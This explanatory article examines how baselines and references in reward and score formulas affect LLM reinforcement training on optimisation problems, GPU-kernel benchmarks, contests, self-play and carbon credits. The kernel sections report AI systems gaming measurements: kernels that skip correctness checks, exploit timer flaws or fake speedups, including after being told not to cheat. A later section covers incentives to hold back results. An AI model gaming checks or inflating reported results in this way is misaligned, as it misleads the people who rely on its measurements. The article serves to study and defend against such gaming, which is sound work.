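The paper places the ratio between 0 and 1, but the formula does not enforce the upper limit. If the heuristic found only the greedy tour of 125 on Route A and the model found the tour of 110, the ratio would be 1.14. The same team's follow-up, *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), uses the same reward and shows that ratios above 1 occur. One model it tests, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave feasible answers to 97.0% of the scheduling instances, yet its average ratio was 97.5% with infeasible answers counted as 0. Its feasible schedules must therefore have averaged slightly more than 1. Ratios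 above 1 do no harm in training, because a solution that beats the heuristic deserves a higher reward.

The balance between the two parts matters more. For answers in the right format, the totals are:

| Solution | Reward |
|---|---|
| Infeasible | −0.5 |
| Feasible but extremely poor | Just above 1 |
| Half as good as the heuristic's | 1.5 |
| As good as the heuristic's | 2 |

Moving from an infeasible answer to a barely feasible one adds 1.5 to the reward, while all further improvement up to the heuristic's level adds 1. The penalty for infeasible answers also discourages ambitious changes. If the model has a solution with a ratio of 0.5, it could try to improve it to match the heuristic. Success would add 0.5 to the reward and an infeasible result would subtract 2, so the attempt is worthwhile only if it fails less than 20% of the time. If infeasible answers had a ratio of 0 and no further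 penalty, the limit would be 50%.

### More feasible answers, but few better ones

On 1,000 test instances, training raised the share of feasible answers from 29.6% to 93.1% and the average ratio from 14.6% to 46.6%. The average ratio counts infeasible answers as 0, so it rises with the number of feasible answers even if their quality stays the same. Dividing it by the share of feasible answers gives the average quality of the feasible ones, which barely changed overall:

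| Category | Feasible before | Feasible after | Quality of feasible answers before | Quality of feasible answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph problems | 11.0% | 89.7% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Scheduling | 40.0% | 85.0% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Graph partitioning | 67.0% | 99.0% | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Subset selection | 26.7% | 93.7% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Route planning | 3.5% | 98.2% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Overall | 29.6% | 93.1% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

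Quality clearly improved only in subset selection, which includes packing a bag. Assuming every answer was in the right format, the average reward on these instances rose from 0.09 to 1.36. Avoided penalties account for 0.95 of that rise. The ratio accounts for the other 0.32, nearly all of it because more answers were feasible.

This calculation has limits. Before training, the model probably succeeded mainly on the easier instances, so its later answers may be better on the same instances even where the average is unchanged. The earlier figure for route planning is based on only about 7 feasible answers. The overall figure also reflects a change in the mix of categories. If quality within each category had stayed the same while feasibility rose as it did, overall quality would have fallen to 0.43. Comparing only the instances that the model solved both before and after training would show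 whether its answers to them improved.

When *Forge* trained the same model with a yes-or-no reward instead of one graded by quality, 86.6% of its answers were feasible but the average ratio was only 17.8%, which puts the quality of the feasible answers at 0.21. The model had apparently learned to give feasible answers that took little effort. The graded reward therefore seems to have prevented a decline in quality more than it improved quality.

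On the travelling salesman problem, even this benefit is hard to see. In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained the model on this problem alone, with and without the heuristic's values in the reward. The feasible tours had a quality ratio of 0.28 without those values and between 0.28 and 0.29 in the six versions that used them. A ratio of 0.29 means a tour about three and a half times as long as the heuristic's. *Forge* calls a valid route three times longer than necessary "functionally useless".

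Other results suggest that better answers were possible. With the same reward, a model with twice as many parameters improved from 0.49 to 0.62. The team also trained the original small model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. Only 56.8% of its answers were feasible, but the feasible ones had a quality of 0.76. This higher quality may be partly due to the model failing on the harder instances. Under the training reward, the imitating model would average 0.78, well below the 1.36 of the model trained by reinforcement.

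### When the anchors cancel

The reward formula is only half of the story, because the training procedure transforms the reward again. Li and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes a group of attempts at each instance. The procedure gives each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an attempt earns credit for doing better than the other attempts at the same task, not merely for having a high reward.

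If the score is linear, the choice of anchors therefore has no effect on training. As in the proof for the two-anchor score, an added constant cancels in the subtraction and a positive multiplier cancels in the division. On Route A, the submission of 110 scored from 0.17 to 0.98 under six pairs of anchors, but without a clamp all six pairs would train a model identically.

Other procedures keep more of the original score. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compares common methods, including some that only subtract an average. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing by the group mean instead of the standard deviation. Suppose a model finds tours of 120, 115, 110 and 105 on Route A. The table gives the advantage of the best tour, with 100 as the reference throughout.

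| Baseline | Subtract the mean | Also divide by the standard deviation | Also divide by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy tour (125) | 0.30 | 1.34 | 0.60 |
| Random tour (400) | 0.025 | 1.34 | 0.026 |
| One-second solver (112) | 0.625 | 1.34 | No training |
| One-second solver (112), clamped | 0.40 | 1.66 | 2.11 |

Subtracting only the mean cancels the baseline's value in the numerator but not the distance between the anchors, so a unit saved on Route B still counts about six times as much as one saved on Route A. GRPO removes this difference between instances.

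*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* develops a method for rewards of 0 or 1 that divides each reward's difference from the mean by the mean, which is the success rate. This makes successes on hard problems count for more. A success has an advantage of 9 on a problem that the model solves once in ten attempts, and 0.11 on one it solves nine times in ten. With graded scores, dividing by the mean makes training depend on the zero point again, and therefore on the baseline. Replacing the greedy tour with the random one as the baseline makes every advantage 23 times smaller. With the one-second solver as the baseline, the mean score is slightly below 0, and the published procedure skips any group whose mean is not positive.

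Clamping changes the result under all three methods. With the one-second solver as the baseline, the floor gives the tours of 120 and 115 the same score. Under GRPO, the advantage of the tour of 110 falls from 0.45 to −0.09, so training now makes that tour slightly less likely.

GRPO's normalisation does not cancel a curve in the score either. If the score is the reference divided by the cost, the tour of 105 gets an advantage of 1.38 instead of 1.34. The reference itself does cancel, because it multiplies every ratio in the group. In *NP-ENGINE*, the heuristic's value therefore has no effect on training when all the answers in a group are feasible and in the right format, and dividing 1 by the cost would work just as well. For such groups, a training system can judge quality without a near-optimal solution, whereas *Forge* argues that it would have to return to yes-or-no feedback.

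### Fixed penalties and groups with equal scores

The heuristic's value does matter when a group also contains infeasible answers, because their penalty stays fixed while the ratios grow or shrink. Suppose a group has four feasible answers with ratios of 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. If one of the middle answers is infeasible instead, its advantage is −1.71, and the others get 0.34, 0.57 and 0.80. The answer with a ratio of 0.3 now has a positive advantage, and the difference between the best and worst feasible answers' advantages has fallen from 2.83 to 0.46.

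Training therefore teaches the model mainly to give feasible answers until failures become rare, after which differences in quality determine the advantages. By the end of training, 98.2% of the model's answers to the route-planning test instances were feasible, so in many training groups the answers must have differed only in quality. This makes the route-planning result harder to explain by the size of the penalty alone. Training may have been too short, or the model may be unable to work out a good tour in text within its limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words).

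A floor on the score can erase the differences between attempts. If every attempt in a group is worse than the baseline, a clamped score gives each of them 0. The mean is then 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, even if one attempt nearly matched the baseline and the rest were far worse. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of beating the baseline, a group of 16 has a 19% chance of containing no success. If each attempt has a 1% chance, that rises to 85%. A cap has the same effect when every attempt reaches it.

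Designers can avoid empty groups by removing the floor, choosing a weaker baseline or starting with easier instances, as Li and colleagues did. Removing the floor seems the best choice under GRPO, because the model then learns as much from a group below the baseline as from any other.

### Averages over several instances

The anchors cancel only if the procedure compares attempts on a single instance. When a model writes a program that runs on several instances, the evaluator usually averages the scores before calculating the advantages, so each instance's anchors determine its weight. The same problem arises in a common variant that takes the mean and standard deviation over a whole batch of different tasks.

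Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, tested several remedies. They trained two models on 12 contest tasks and ran each program on 10 hidden instances. They then measured the models' ratings on ALE-Bench:

| Reward | Qwen3-8B | GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 845 | 805 |
| Average of raw objective values | 903 | 886 |
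| Values normalised within each instance | 935 | 929 |
| Ranks within each instance, evenly spaced | 960 | 931 |
| Ranks with a bonus for the best program | 987 | 962 |

Normalising scores within each instance removes differences in scale between instances. Using ranks within each instance also removes the effect of any transformation that preserves the order of solutions. Neither method requires a baseline or a reference.

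The last method assigns 1 to the best program on an instance, −1 to an infeasible one, and values between −0.5 and 0.5 to the others. Its purpose is to protect rare discoveries. If a group contains one excellent program and ten versions of an ordinary one, each ordinary version may have only a small positive advantage, but together they can influence the model more than the excellent program does.

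Lin and colleagues also conclude that training on raw values did not carry over to ordinary programming tests, in which a program is either right or wrong. Their results support this for Qwen3-8B but not for GLM-Z1-9B, whose average on all three tests improved after training on raw values, although by less than after training on the ranks with a bonus.

### When luck affects the whole group

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make models extremely overconfident when outcomes are partly random. Bereket and Leskovec found this when they used GRPO, which includes the division, to train models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In an experiment with simulated data, the average difference between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239 with GRPO and 0.002 without the division. For a language model trained on real gene experiments, the error was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036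 without the division.

The same can happen in route planning. Suppose a motorway route takes 80 minutes on four days out of five and 180 minutes on the fifth, when there is a traffic jam. A back road always takes 90 minutes. The motorway averages 100 minutes, so the back road is better.

Now suppose half of the attempts in each group choose each route, and the evaluator tests the whole group on the same day. On a clear day, the motorway is 5 minutes faster than the group's average, and on a bad day it is 45 minutes slower. Without division, the motorway's average advantage is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 45, or −5, and the model learns to avoid it. With division, the advantage is 1 on a clear day and −1 on a bad one, for an average of 0.6. The model learns to take the motorway because GRPO gives a 10-minute saving the same weight as a 90-minute loss.

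### Searching for one excellent solution

Some recent systems train a model while it works on a single problem. The aim is to find one solution better than any known, so the average quality of the attempts no longer matters.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, have a model edit programs from a growing collection of its earlier ones. If the resulting program produces a valid solution, the full reward formula is

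3 × (clamped two-anchor score)^*α*

The exponent *α* is at least 1, and larger values concentrate the reward near the reference. Failures have fixed rewards: −0.4 for a response without an edit, −0.3 for one that repeats an existing program, −0.2 for a program that produces no solution and −0.1 for an invalid solution. The penalty for repetition stops the model from collecting a high reward by resubmitting its best program.

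In *ThetaEvolve*, a valid solution no better than the baseline earns only 0.1 more than an invalid one, and reaching the reference adds another 3. In *NP-ENGINE*, these figures are 1.5 and 1, so *ThetaEvolve* gives far more weight to quality relative to validity.

Wang and colleagues use the formula mainly for objectives with a narrow range, such as 0.90 to 0.96, where raw values would differ too little. They train with GRPO, so if *α* is 1, stretching the range makes no difference to a group made up only of valid solutions between the anchors. It does matter when the group also includes invalid solutions, because these receive fixed penalties. Suppose a group has two invalid solutions and two valid ones with values of 0.94 and 0.95, where higher is better. With the raw values as rewards, the valid solutions have advantages of 0.99 and 1.01. With anchors at 0.91 and 0.96, the advantages are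 0.71 and 1.25, so the better solution gets clearly more credit.

The team compared rewards on a mathematical problem in which the program constructs a function and a lower value is better:

| Model and training | Average of final values | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter model, no training | 1.6766 | 1.6123 |
| Same model, reward for format only | 1.6783 | 1.6744 |
| Same model, anchors 3.2 and 1.4557, *α* = 3 | 1.6535 | 1.6231 |
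| Same model, anchors 2.5 and 1.5, *α* = 1 | 1.6412 | 1.6053 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, no training | 1.5491 | 1.5084 |
| Same model, anchors 3.2 and 1.4557, *α* = 3 | 1.5210 | 1.4930 |

Training on the objective improved the average for both models, although the searches without training ran for more steps. Rewarding only the format did not help.

Wang and colleagues suggest that an exponent of 3 is too aggressive for the smaller model, whose values were still between 1.8 and 2.0 after 20 steps. But the two reward formulas have similar slopes in that range. An improvement from 2.0 to 1.8 adds 0.57 to the reward with the exponent and 0.60 without it. The difference in the results may therefore have another cause, such as chance, since each main result comes from only three runs.

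They recommend running the search without training first and setting the anchors from the values it reaches. If that is too expensive, they recommend a narrow range and an exponent of 1. With a narrow range, however, an edited program earns nothing for improving on the initial program's value of 3.16 until its own value falls below 2.5.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) use no anchors. The reward for a kernel is 1 divided by its running time, and the reward for a mathematical bound to be minimised is 1 divided by the bound. Invalid solutions get 0. They point out that kernels taking 2,000 and 1,900 microseconds get nearly the same reward, although the improvement may require a breakthrough. In a group made up of these two kernels and two invalid ones, GRPO gives the slower valid kernel an advantage of 0.95 and the faster one 1.05.

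The team changed how training uses the reward, not the reward itself. Each attempt gets a weight of *e*^(*β* × reward), and its advantage is that weight divided by an average weight for the group, minus 1. A large *β* gives most of the weight to the best attempts. The procedure chooses *β* separately for each group so that the weights are always equally concentrated, about as much as if half of the attempts shared all the weight. Adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive number therefore doesn't change the advantages. If *β* were instead fixed at 2, two attempts with rewards 0.1 apart would have weights that differ by a factor of 1.2, and multiplying the rewards by 10 would raise that factor to 7.4.

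Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested these choices on a kernel for which the best human entry takes 1,371 microseconds. Most versions can start new attempts from earlier solutions. The standard method selects these solutions by their results and by how often it has already tried them.

| Training | Starting from earlier solutions | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted towards the best, *β* adjusted | Yes | 1,203 |
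| Weighted towards the best, *β* = 2 | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| Weighted towards the best, *β* adjusted | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| None | No | 5,352 |

Training on the average reward was barely better than no training, whereas weighting the best attempts and adjusting *β* cut the time by about 40%. These are the best kernels from individual runs, so the smaller differences may be due to luck. But without earlier solutions to build on, even the best training method found nothing close to the human kernel.

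## When the scored party can influence the baseline

The best kernel that Yuksekgonul and colleagues found runs in 1,203 microseconds and the best human entry runs in 1,371, so the speedup over the human baseline is 1.14. To reach a speedup of 2, the new kernel would have to run in about 686 microseconds. The speedup would also be 2 if the new kernel stayed the same and the human kernel took 2,406 microseconds, or if a faulty clock recorded that time for it. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the new kernel's time fell or the baseline time rose.

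A two-anchor score limits what anyone can gain from a worse baseline, but not from a worse reference. On Route A, doubling the baseline from 125 to 250 raises the submission's score from 0.60 to 140/150, or 0.93, and no baseline can raise it to 1. Raising the reference from 100 to 110 gives the same submission full marks, so worsening the reference is a more effective way to inflate the score.

### Inflated speedups of GPU kernels

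The best-documented cases come from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in which a system replaces code written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with a faster kernel. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI used KernelBench to test a system in which language models write kernels and repeatedly improve them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) reported a median speedup of 1.34 across all tasks, and 1.52 across the 186 on which the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. It also reported speedups of 50 or more for some operations.

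Outside programmers could not confirm the speedups Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. Within days, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report, says Ha expected the true gain to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or a speedup between 1.1 and 2 times if he meant gains in speed.

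The largest speedups in the original report are more suspect than its medians. If 10 of 250 kernels falsely showed a speedup of 50 instead of 1, the mean would rise by 1.96, but the median would hardly move.

In September 2025, the company published a new version of the system and a stricter benchmark. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new system got an average speedup of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding the tasks whose flaws allowed cheating lowered the average to 1.49. Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120, which shows how much a few flawed tasks can add to a mean. These figures don't correct the February ones, because the system, the tasks and the kind of average all changed.

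Some of the flaws were in the tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's designers, reports that the evaluation group METR had removed 43 tasks from its own tests. On some of these, the correct output was so close to zero, or varied so little, that a kernel could pass the check without doing the calculation. Dozens of other tasks ran for only microseconds, so starting a kernel could take longer than the calculation. The designers made these tasks larger.

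Training a model on speedups rewards it for exploiting flaws in how they are measured. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model with the speedup as its reward. At first, the timer missed part of the work done by 82 of the model's 250 kernels, and the overall speedup was 18×. After the researchers changed the timing and added other safeguards, the final system had a mean speedup of 3.12× and a median of 1.42×.

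The researchers guarded against random errors by running the baseline and the new kernel in random order for up to half an hour, and by repeating the test on a second processor if the speedup was above 3. These checks catch lucky measurements, but not a loophole in the timing, which gives the same false speedup on every processor.

One of the later safeguards limits each reward to 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. *CUDA-L1* justifies the number by calling a speedup of 1.5 significant, but the formula applies it to standard deviations, not speedups. The limit also leaves an incentive to produce false speedups. Suppose seven of eight kernels run at the baseline's speed and the eighth falsely shows a speedup of 50. The false result is 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, and the limit lowers it to 1.5. The other seven are at −0.38, so training still favours the false one.

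### Checking the kernels afterwards

Another approach is to let the system search freely and remove suspicious results before calculating the average. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did this for 59 KernelBench tasks, with 40 attempts at each. Removing those results lowered the geometric mean speedup of one version of its GPT-5.2 agent from 5.34 to 2.85.

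The first check compares a kernel's time with the shortest time the hardware allows. In Stanford Scaling Intelligence's example, an H100 processor needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 16-bit arithmetic, so a shorter measured time must be wrong. This limit doesn't depend on any baseline, but it only catches extreme claims. If PyTorch took 0.30 milliseconds, a false time of 0.20 milliseconds would pass and show a 1.5-times speedup. In the GPT-5.2 study, most of the cheating kernels were too slow for this check to catch, and a language model that reviewed the code found many more.

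A third check removes solutions that only call existing library functions. One version of the study's GPT-5-mini agent had a speedup of 1.27 with this filter and 2.28 without it. The excluded solutions work, and a user who only wants faster code would keep them, but the researchers wanted to measure the ability to write kernels.

The checks were still needed when the model was told not to cheat. New instructions to the same GPT-5-mini agent reduced library-only attempts from 345 to 51, but attempts that cheated in other ways rose from 50 to 95.

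### When the slow baseline matters more than the cheating

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, measured how much each side of the ratio contributes. KernelBench normally times PyTorch without a faster, slightly less precise method of multiplying matrices, which users can switch on with one line of code. A kernel that uses this method gets credit for a speedup that any user could already have had. Zhang and colleagues switched on the faster method for the baseline. They also ran each kernel on hidden inputs, made by enlarging, shrinking or negating the standard ones.

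Together, the faster baseline and the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch. On tasks that combine several operations, the faster baseline alone lowered the speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it to 0.85. On tasks with a single operation, the hidden tests lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline then lowered it to 0.90. One kernel with an apparent speedup of 374 had skipped its calculation, because the standard inputs made it unnecessary.

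The 0.88 does not show that the model cannot write fast kernels. In 16-bit arithmetic, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 scored 1.63 on the tasks that combine several operations. However, the corrected baseline is still not the strongest available. PyTorch can also compile a whole calculation into fused kernels, and Zhang and colleagues expect the models to look worse against a compiled baseline on the more complex tasks.

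In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) re-timed 132 kernels from *CUDA-L1* and the AI CUDA Engineer. The median speedup was 1.28 in the original claims and 1.09 on their machine. They warn that this does not prove the claims were exaggerated, because the hardware, software and inputs may have differed. The warning seems justified, because for the 22 kernels that passed all their checks, the median speedup was higher on their machine (1.51) than in the claims (1.15).

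Of the other 110 kernels, 93 failed a check and 17 remained unresolved. Most of those that failed used an existing library for the main calculation. The audit's rules forbid this, but not all of the original benchmarks did.

Before reporting any speedup, the auditors also timed two copies of the baseline against each other, which should give a ratio of 1. If the timings varied too much, as they did for 394 of 577 kernels, the auditors did not report a speedup. The test takes little compute and can be run without knowing how a kernel might cheat.

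A faulty check can also remove a real result. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) compares each kernel with the fastest of three baselines and times it again in a separate process. At one point, the researchers' timing code let the processor slow down between trials, and they withdrew a real speedup.

The table collects the main figures. The rows use different averages, so they are not comparable with one another.

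| Source | Sample | Average | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues (September 2025) | 200 tasks | Mean | 3.13 | 1.49 | Flawed tasks removed |
| *CUDA-L1* | 250 tasks | Overall figure, then mean | 18 | 3.12 | Timing repaired, other safeguards added |
| *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* | 59 tasks | Geometric mean | 5.34 | 2.85 | Suspicious kernels removed |
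| Zhang and colleagues | 247 tasks | Geometric mean | 1.43 | 0.88 | Faster baseline, hidden tests |
| Li and colleagues | 132 kernels | Median | 1.28 | 1.09 | Timed on another machine |

### What isolation protects

Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent the system from tampering with the measurement. In *Frontier-Eng*, the agent cannot change the evaluator or the reference data. Its solutions run in temporary directories that contain only the files they need, and the benchmark takes the score from the evaluator's output, so a solution cannot write itself a high score. Where possible, the evaluators also use several random seeds or scenarios.

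In *FrontierCS 2*, Mang and colleagues run the agent and the evaluator in separate sandboxes, closed environments with no direct access to each other. A program connecting them passes on only the agent's submissions and its calls to the language model. The agent sees only its development scores and how many development tests met each threshold. It never sees the evaluator or the reference's score, and the hidden final tests include new seeds, queries or inputs. On tasks that need a graphics processor, only the evaluator can use the one that times the submission against the reference.

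These measures would stop an agent from editing the baseline or copying the expected answers, but they cannot keep the submission away from the evaluator, which has to run it. In Sakana AI's case, the kernels exploited a flaw in the evaluation code while they were being tested. The evaluation therefore needs a barrier between the submitted code and the timer as well as a sandbox around the agent.

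A read-only evaluator can also be wrong. One task in *Frontier-Eng* asks for a fast and safe way to charge a battery, and a simulator the agent cannot modify calculates the result. *Frontier-Eng* states that the agent "cannot game the score without actually improving the charging physics", but strictly the agent has to improve the simulated physics. If the simulator underestimates the damage from one kind of charging, an agent can exploit the error without touching the code. Hidden tests help only if they differ from the visible ones in the relevant respect, and new battery data would not reveal an error in the simulator's equations.

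Li and colleagues tested six ordinary checking programs, which decide whether to accept a kernel. Of the accepted kernels with conclusive audit results, 52% to 67% broke at least one of the audit's rules. The programs also rejected 5% to 12% of the kernels that passed the audit. The sample included kernels the auditors had built as test cases, so these shares don't show how common such errors are in practice.

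Isolation doesn't restrict the people who publish the score either. A company that tests its own system can choose the baseline, the hardware and the tasks. A weak baseline passes all of these safeguards if it is reported honestly.

### When rivals set the baseline

In a contest, the best entry can serve as the reference. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs the programming contests behind ALE-Bench. Imajuku and colleagues report that a contest typically attracts about 1,000 people, who can keep submitting better programs for a few hours or up to two weeks. The programs run on hidden test cases, and the longer contests use a larger set of new cases for the final ranking.

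Some of these contests give each test case a ratio score, with the best result anyone achieved on it as the reference, and add up the scores over all the cases. Nobody needs to know the optimum, and every case has a maximum score of 1.

Suppose Ann and Ben are the only entrants, and each must plan one route for each of two cases. Ann's routes both cost 100 and Ben's both cost 125, so Ann scores 2 and Ben scores 1.60. Ben then finds a route costing 80 for the first case. Ann's score on that case falls from 1 to 0.80, although her route has not changed, and she and Ben now tie at 1.80.

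A third entrant, Cara, can break the tie in either direction without winning:

| Costs on the two cases | Ann's total | Ben's total | Cara's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (100, 100), Ben (125, 125) | 2 | 1.60 | |
| Ann (100, 100), Ben (80, 125) | 1.80 | 1.80 | |
| The same, and Cara (40, 400) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| The same, and Cara (400, 50) | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.20 |

Cara's excellent result on one case lowers both rivals' scores there and shrinks the difference between them, so the other case decides who comes first. Ann could therefore benefit from a friend who solves only the first case well. A contest with this kind of score has to stop people from entering twice under different names or coordinating their entries.

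The moving reference also gives a competitor with full marks a reason to keep improving. In the first row, Ann has full marks on both cases. If she cuts the cost of her second route from 100 to 50, her own score stays at 2, but Ben's score on that case falls from 0.80 to 0.40. She would not have this reason to improve if a fixed reference gave everyone full marks at 100.

Imajuku and colleagues rank each AI system against stored results from the original contests, so a new system cannot change the scores of the humans or of other systems. The humans also cannot improve their stored results in response, although contestants often beat the best contest result when they keep working on the problem afterwards. A system that would have won the contest may therefore still do worse than the same people did later.

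### When past results set the baseline

A system can also compete against itself. Game-playing programs improve by playing against copies of themselves, and *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Fu and colleagues, 2018) adapts this training method to problems with only one player. It turns each result into a win or a loss by comparing it with the system's own recent results.

The method keeps a list of recent results and sets a threshold at a chosen percentile of them, such as the 75th. A new result above the threshold earns a reward of 1, and one below it earns −1. A result equal to the threshold earns 1 or −1 at random, unless the solution is perfect. This stops the system from settling for a result it can already repeat.

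Suppose a system plans routes, and 75 of its last 100 routes cost more than 115. A route costing 114 counts as a win. After more training, 75 of the last 100 cost more than 108, and the same route now counts as a loss. Roughly a quarter of the routes win at every stage, so the system gets some positive rewards early in training and still gets some negative ones later.

The method needs only the order of results, like the ranks that Lin and colleagues used, and no outside baseline or reference. But the share of wins doesn't measure progress, so the designer has to track the raw costs. The instances must also be similar, because if short and long routes share a threshold, the reward depends mostly on which kind the system happened to get.

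Laterre and colleagues applied the method to packing items into two- and three-dimensional bins, where it beat a general search method, heuristics and integer programming solvers. Wang, Preuss and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning*, then used it for a pencil-and-paper game in which the player tries to make as many moves as possible. Their system reached 67 moves, one short of the best human result, but an earlier search program had reached 82. A system rewarded for beating its own record can thus improve steadily and still end up well short of the best known solution. GRPO also compares a model with itself, but it uses other attempts at the same instance instead of older results.

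A system that sets its own baseline can collect rewards without making progress. Suppose the reward is the share of the previous attempt's cost that a new attempt saves, with a floor at 0. Cutting the cost from 125 to 100 earns 0.20. If the next attempt goes back to 125, the floor prevents a penalty, and the one after that can earn 0.20 again by returning to 100. The system can repeat this cycle forever. Comparing each attempt with the best earlier result prevents this, because returning to 100 then earns nothing.

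### When holding back pays

People whose targets depend on their past results can gain by performing worse than they could. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analysed this *ratchet effect*, which economists knew from Soviet factories. Managers there got a bonus for exceeding the plan, but the planners then raised the next plan.

In a simple version of the model, the manager receives a bonus of *b* for each unit above the target and loses *b* for each unit below it. The next target is the current one plus a fraction *λ* of the surplus. Suppose *b* is 1 euro, *λ* is 0.5 and the interest rate is 10% a year. One extra unit this year earns 1 euro. It also raises the target by 0.5 next year, 0.25 the year after, 0.125 the year after that, and so on, if the manager's later results stay the same. The lost bonuses are worth

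0.5/1.1 + 0.25/1.1² + 0.125/1.1³ + … = 0.83 euros

today, so the manager really gains only 0.17 euros from the extra unit. With an interest rate of *r*, the general formula for the gain is

*b* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*)

A manager does better by holding back when the effort for an extra unit is worth more to them than this amount. In the example, a manager with a fixed target would make any improvement that takes less than 1 euro's worth of effort, but one with a moving target would make only those that take less than 0.17 euros' worth. The gain from an extra unit is smaller when the target responds more strongly to results, and larger when the manager cares less about the future. A manager who will leave at the end of the year gets the full euro and has no reason to hold back.

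In this version, even a small gain is worth having if it takes no effort. That changes if targets can only rise. If the extra unit raises the target by 0.5 permanently and the manager's later results only match the old target, the manager loses 0.50 euros every year. At 10% interest, that is equivalent to losing 5 euros today, so the manager would hide even an improvement that took no effort.

The same calculation applies to benchmarks such as *FrontierCS*, whose maintainers can raise the reference when systems approach it. A developer could in principle hold back a strong result to keep the reference low, but the effect depends on how much the developer's own results move it. If several rivals are about to beat the reference anyway, holding back barely affects it and gives up the lead.

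Ranked reward also has a rising threshold, but the usual training procedure gives the system no incentive to underperform. The procedure credits each attempt only with its own reward, which a lower threshold later does not increase. In Weitzman's formula, this corresponds to a manager who ignores the future. The incentive would return if the designer trained the system on the sum of its rewards over many attempts while the threshold kept moving.

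### Credits for extra waste gas

A baseline that depends on current behaviour can reward a party for making things worse. A project earns carbon credits for the difference between its emissions and a baseline, which is an estimate of what it would have emitted without the scheme. Under the rules of the Kyoto Protocol's first period, destroying one tonne of HFC-23, a waste gas from the production of a common refrigerant, counted as avoiding 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The credits can be worth far more than it costs to destroy the gas.

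Suppose a factory normally produces 10 tonnes of HFC-23 a year and destroys all of it. If the baseline is the amount it would otherwise have released, the factory earns 117,000 credits. If it adjusts its process to produce 15 tonnes and destroys those too, it earns 175,500. It releases none of the gas in either case, so the extra 58,500 credits bring no climate benefit, but whoever buys them can emit another 58,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

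Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia*, found that factories did respond this way. They studied all the Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6, another strong greenhouse gas, under one of the Protocol's credit schemes. All of them increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits for the additional gas. The timing is strong evidence that the credits caused the increase. A baseline fixed at the 10 tonnes the factory produced before the scheme would have given it no credits for the other 5.
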